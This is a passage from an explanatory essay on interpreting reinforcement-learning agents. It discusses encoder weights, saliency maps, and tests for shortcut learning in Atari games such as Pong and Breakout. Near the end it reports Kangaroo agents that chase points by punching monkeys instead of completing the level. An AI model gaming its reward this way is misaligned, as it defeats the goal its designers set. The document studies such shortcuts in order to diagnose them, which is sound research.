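Learned features therefore seem to matter a good deal when the agent has to react to surprises. But the evidence is weak, because the three runs in the middle row share the same random starting point and are compared with only one trained network, which learned from reward instead of pre-training.

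The lesson for WSA is that an encoder can support a good score without any meaningful pre-training. Piccoli and colleagues do report a score of only about 9 in Breakout with encoders that were not pre-trained. But those encoders kept changing while the policy was learning from them, which may have been the main reason for the low score. None of the paper's three extra baselines used frozen random encoders.

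A direct test would replace the segmentation encoder with a frozen, randomly initialized copy of the same network and train a new agent. If the copy also received the highest weight, and its weight also rose late in the game, pre-training on moving objects could not explain this pattern. If the weight or the score fell sharply, that explanation would become more plausible.

### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

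An agent can appear to use the right information while relying on something correlated with it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an example in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their agent receives the positions of objects instead of pixels, and they converted its policy into a decision tree so that a person can follow each choice. On a sample frame, the tree chose a move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

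This works because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's is above 0.99, so a policy that follows the opponent nearly always makes the same move as one that follows the ball. The invented heights below show when the two policies make different moves.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Agent's paddle | Move if following the ball | Move if following the opponent |
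|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 60 | 58 | 40 | Up | Up |
| Ordinary play | 25 | 27 | 40 | Down | Down |
| Opponent held still | 25 | 58 | 40 | Down | Up |

Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent in Pong while it continued to play. Their own agent and standard pixel-based agents both fell to about the level of random play. Yet the pixel-based agents' importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play the game.

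A screen without an opponent is also unfamiliar, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that the pixel agents were following the opponent. A better test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving once it has returned the ball. When Piccoli and colleagues ran this test, WSA won by an average of 13.6 points, while an end-to-end agent lost by 12.6 and random play lost by 20.1. WSA had won by 21 in the ordinary game, so it may depend somewhat on the opponent's position, but apparently much less than the end-to-end agent does.

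The weights could not have shown this difference. In Pong, the segmentation encoder marks the ball and both paddles, so an agent that follows the ball and an agent that follows the opponent could use the same embedding with the same weight.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) extended this kind of test to many Atari games. It used alterations that should make the game easier or leave the difficulty about the same, such as stopping the cars in Freeway, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the game had become harder. The study also tested more than 120 people, who scored higher in the altered version of 13 of 15 games, whereas even the most robust pixel agent lost over half its score in 10.

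Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The drops show that the agents depended on something the alterations disturbed, but not what it was in each game. An agent might also fail because its network handles unfamiliar screens badly. Delfosse and colleagues could identify a specific shortcut in Pong because they could read the decision tree.

### What happened when researchers tested their explanations

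Atrey and colleagues surveyed 46 saliency claims and found that researchers had tested few of them. Researchers had tested none of the nine that came from attention built into the agent, the closest equivalent to WSA's weights. In 40 cases, the researchers described where the agent was focusing and also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Some of these explanations would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver on the screen but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

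Atrey and colleagues tested a more definite explanation in Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to guide its route, since the same score tends to appear at the same point in every game. They altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000.

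Altering the display reduced the agent's reward by an amount that depended on the alteration, so the display did matter. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game, and changes in saliency barely correlated with changes in reward (coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27). Similarly, a WSA encoder could keep its usual weight while the information in its embedding became useless or misleading.

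In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to make saliency more testable. For 50 fixed Breakout screens, they added up the saliency of the pixels in each object (the ball, paddle, bricks and score). They defined the agent's attention to an object as that object's average share of the saliency. They repeated the measurement throughout training for ten agents with each of four learning algorithms, then changed the colour of the bricks.

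| Algorithm | Approximate final score | Attention to the bricks | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | 400 | 20% | Little or none |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Loss of nearly all points |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Loss of nearly all points |

QR-DQN is the fairest comparison with A2C and PPO because their scores are similar. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which altered about as many pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. So the vulnerable agents were sensitive to the bricks in particular, as their attention had suggested.

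The four algorithms differ in many ways, but an experiment within DQN also supports the link. DQN learns repeatedly from a store of past experience. Enlarging the store raised attention to the bricks from about 25 to 60 per cent, and agents with a smaller store performed better with new brick colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

Piccoli and colleagues' own end-to-end agent scored only about 13 in recoloured Breakout, which seems to contradict the robustness of PPO in the table. However, they also recoloured the paddle, which could explain the difference, since PPO agents attend relatively little to the bricks.

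Even this fairly strong evidence doesn't establish the agent's reason. An agent that depends on the bricks might be aiming at gaps, estimating how many points remain, or relying on visual features that stop working when the colours change. Beylier and colleagues also measured attention on the same screens throughout training, to make sure that any change in attention came from the network. These measurements show how an agent's dependence on the bricks develops, but not when in a game it uses them.

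The same study compares senses in a simulated human arm that presses whichever of four buttons matches a colour on a display. When the buttons stayed in fixed places, the agents attended more to body position (joint angles and similar signals) than to vision. That makes sense, because an agent that has learned where the buttons are needs to see only the display. When Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random, those agents attended significantly more to the buttons.

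This supports the idea that the first group relied on body position because the buttons never moved. But the second group hadn't mastered the task, averaging −4.5 compared with the first group's 76.4, so some of the difference in attention could reflect incomplete learning. Moving the buttons for the first group, without retraining, would test more directly whether those agents could use vision when they needed it.

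### Do such explanations help people?

An explanation could also be useful because it helps people judge a system. Akula and Zhu (2022) tested this in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, with 180 people and a network that identifies birds in photographs. By "attention" they mean heat maps of important pixels, not learned weights, and their study involves no reinforcement learning.

Akula and Zhu showed each participant examples of the network's predictions, either alone or with one of eight kinds of explanation, then asked which images the network would get right and which it would get wrong. They measured trust by how often participants were correct, and combined the two results into a measure of reliance. Neither measure differed significantly between participants who saw heat maps and those who saw no explanation.

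Two other kinds of explanation worked significantly better than heat maps. One named concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other described what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of these two at 7.4 and 7.2, and the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1.

The experiment is too limited to support a claim as strong as the paper's title. Each of the nine groups had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also had no background in computer vision, and a developer might benefit more from a heat map.

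Still, the result is relevant to WSA because encoder weights have a similar limitation. A heat map shows which part of a picture mattered but not what about it mattered. A weight likewise shows which encoder the agent favoured but not what information the agent took from it. The explanations that helped people supplied this missing information. A comparable study of WSA could stop a game at random moments and ask people to predict the paddle's next move, with or without the weights on screen.

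### The case for using weights as leads

The best argument for giving encoder weights a special status is that they are part of the mechanism. The agent multiplies its embeddings by the weights, whereas a saliency map is computed after the event. Recording the weights also takes no extra work and shows exactly when something changed.

The weights are useful for deciding where to look. If an encoder's weight is near zero in every game, a developer can try removing it, which will save time on every step if the score holds up. If the weights shift sharply just before the agent loses a ball, those frames are good ones to inspect. Plotting the weights is worthwhile even if most of these leads turn out to be false, because checking one on saved frames takes little effort.

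Piccoli and colleagues say that the weights help with debugging and refer to their experiments with adding and removing encoders, but they don't describe a fault they found this way. The main fault they describe is the weak first Breakout agent, which they noticed because of its low score. They don't report using the weights to diagnose it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it, and the same seems true of encoder weights. A weight is a cause of the action because it is part of the mechanism that produces it, but so are thousands of other numbers in the network. To call the weight a reason, someone has to add what the encoder detected and why that favoured the action. In the Breakout explanation, both come from the encoder's name and the researchers' knowledge of the game.

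### What a claim about a reason would need

A claim such as "late in the game, the agent moves right because the segmentation encoder shows the ball on the right" has several parts, and each could be false on its own.

| Part of the claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding affects the choice of action | Blank it on saved frames | Only the value estimate changes |
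| The embedding contains the ball's position | Predict the position from it | Predictions fail when the paddle is far from the ball |
| The policy uses that position | Move the ball in the frames this encoder receives | The agent still responds to the true position |
| The ball itself matters, not something that accompanies it | Move the ball and leave everything else in place | The agent's choice stays the same |
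| The agent relies on it more late in the game | Repeat the tests on early and late frames with the ball in similar places | The effect is equally large in both |

WSA is well suited to the third test because its encoders work separately. An experimenter can take a frame with the ball to the left of the paddle, make a copy with the ball on the right, and give the copy to only one encoder. The ball has to move by the same amount in all the recent frames, so that its direction and speed stay the same. The results might look like this:

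| Encoders that receive the altered frames | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| All, including the autoencoder | 0.80 |
| Segmentation only | 0.65 |
| KeyNet only | 0.30 |

In this invented example, changing the ball's position for the segmentation encoder alone produces three quarters of the full effect (0.45 out of 0.60), so the agent gets the position mainly from that encoder. If the probability had risen only to 0.22, that conclusion would be false for this frame, however high the encoder's weight. The experimenter could then move the paddle instead of the ball to find out whether the agent uses the encoder for the paddle's position.

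The encoders never give conflicting ball positions in normal play, so a large displacement might disrupt the policy. Small displacements near the point where the agent switches from left to right would be safer. Repeating the test with the original weights held fixed would separate the embedding's direct effect from its effect through the weights.

A full explanation also has to say what the action is for. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to rescue her joey. The agents scored well but never finished a level, because they stayed at the bottom punching monkeys for points. A high weight on an encoder that detects monkeys would fit either an agent that seeks monkeys out or one that avoids them on its way to the joey. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could remove the points for punching, retrain the agent, and see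 whether it starts to climb.
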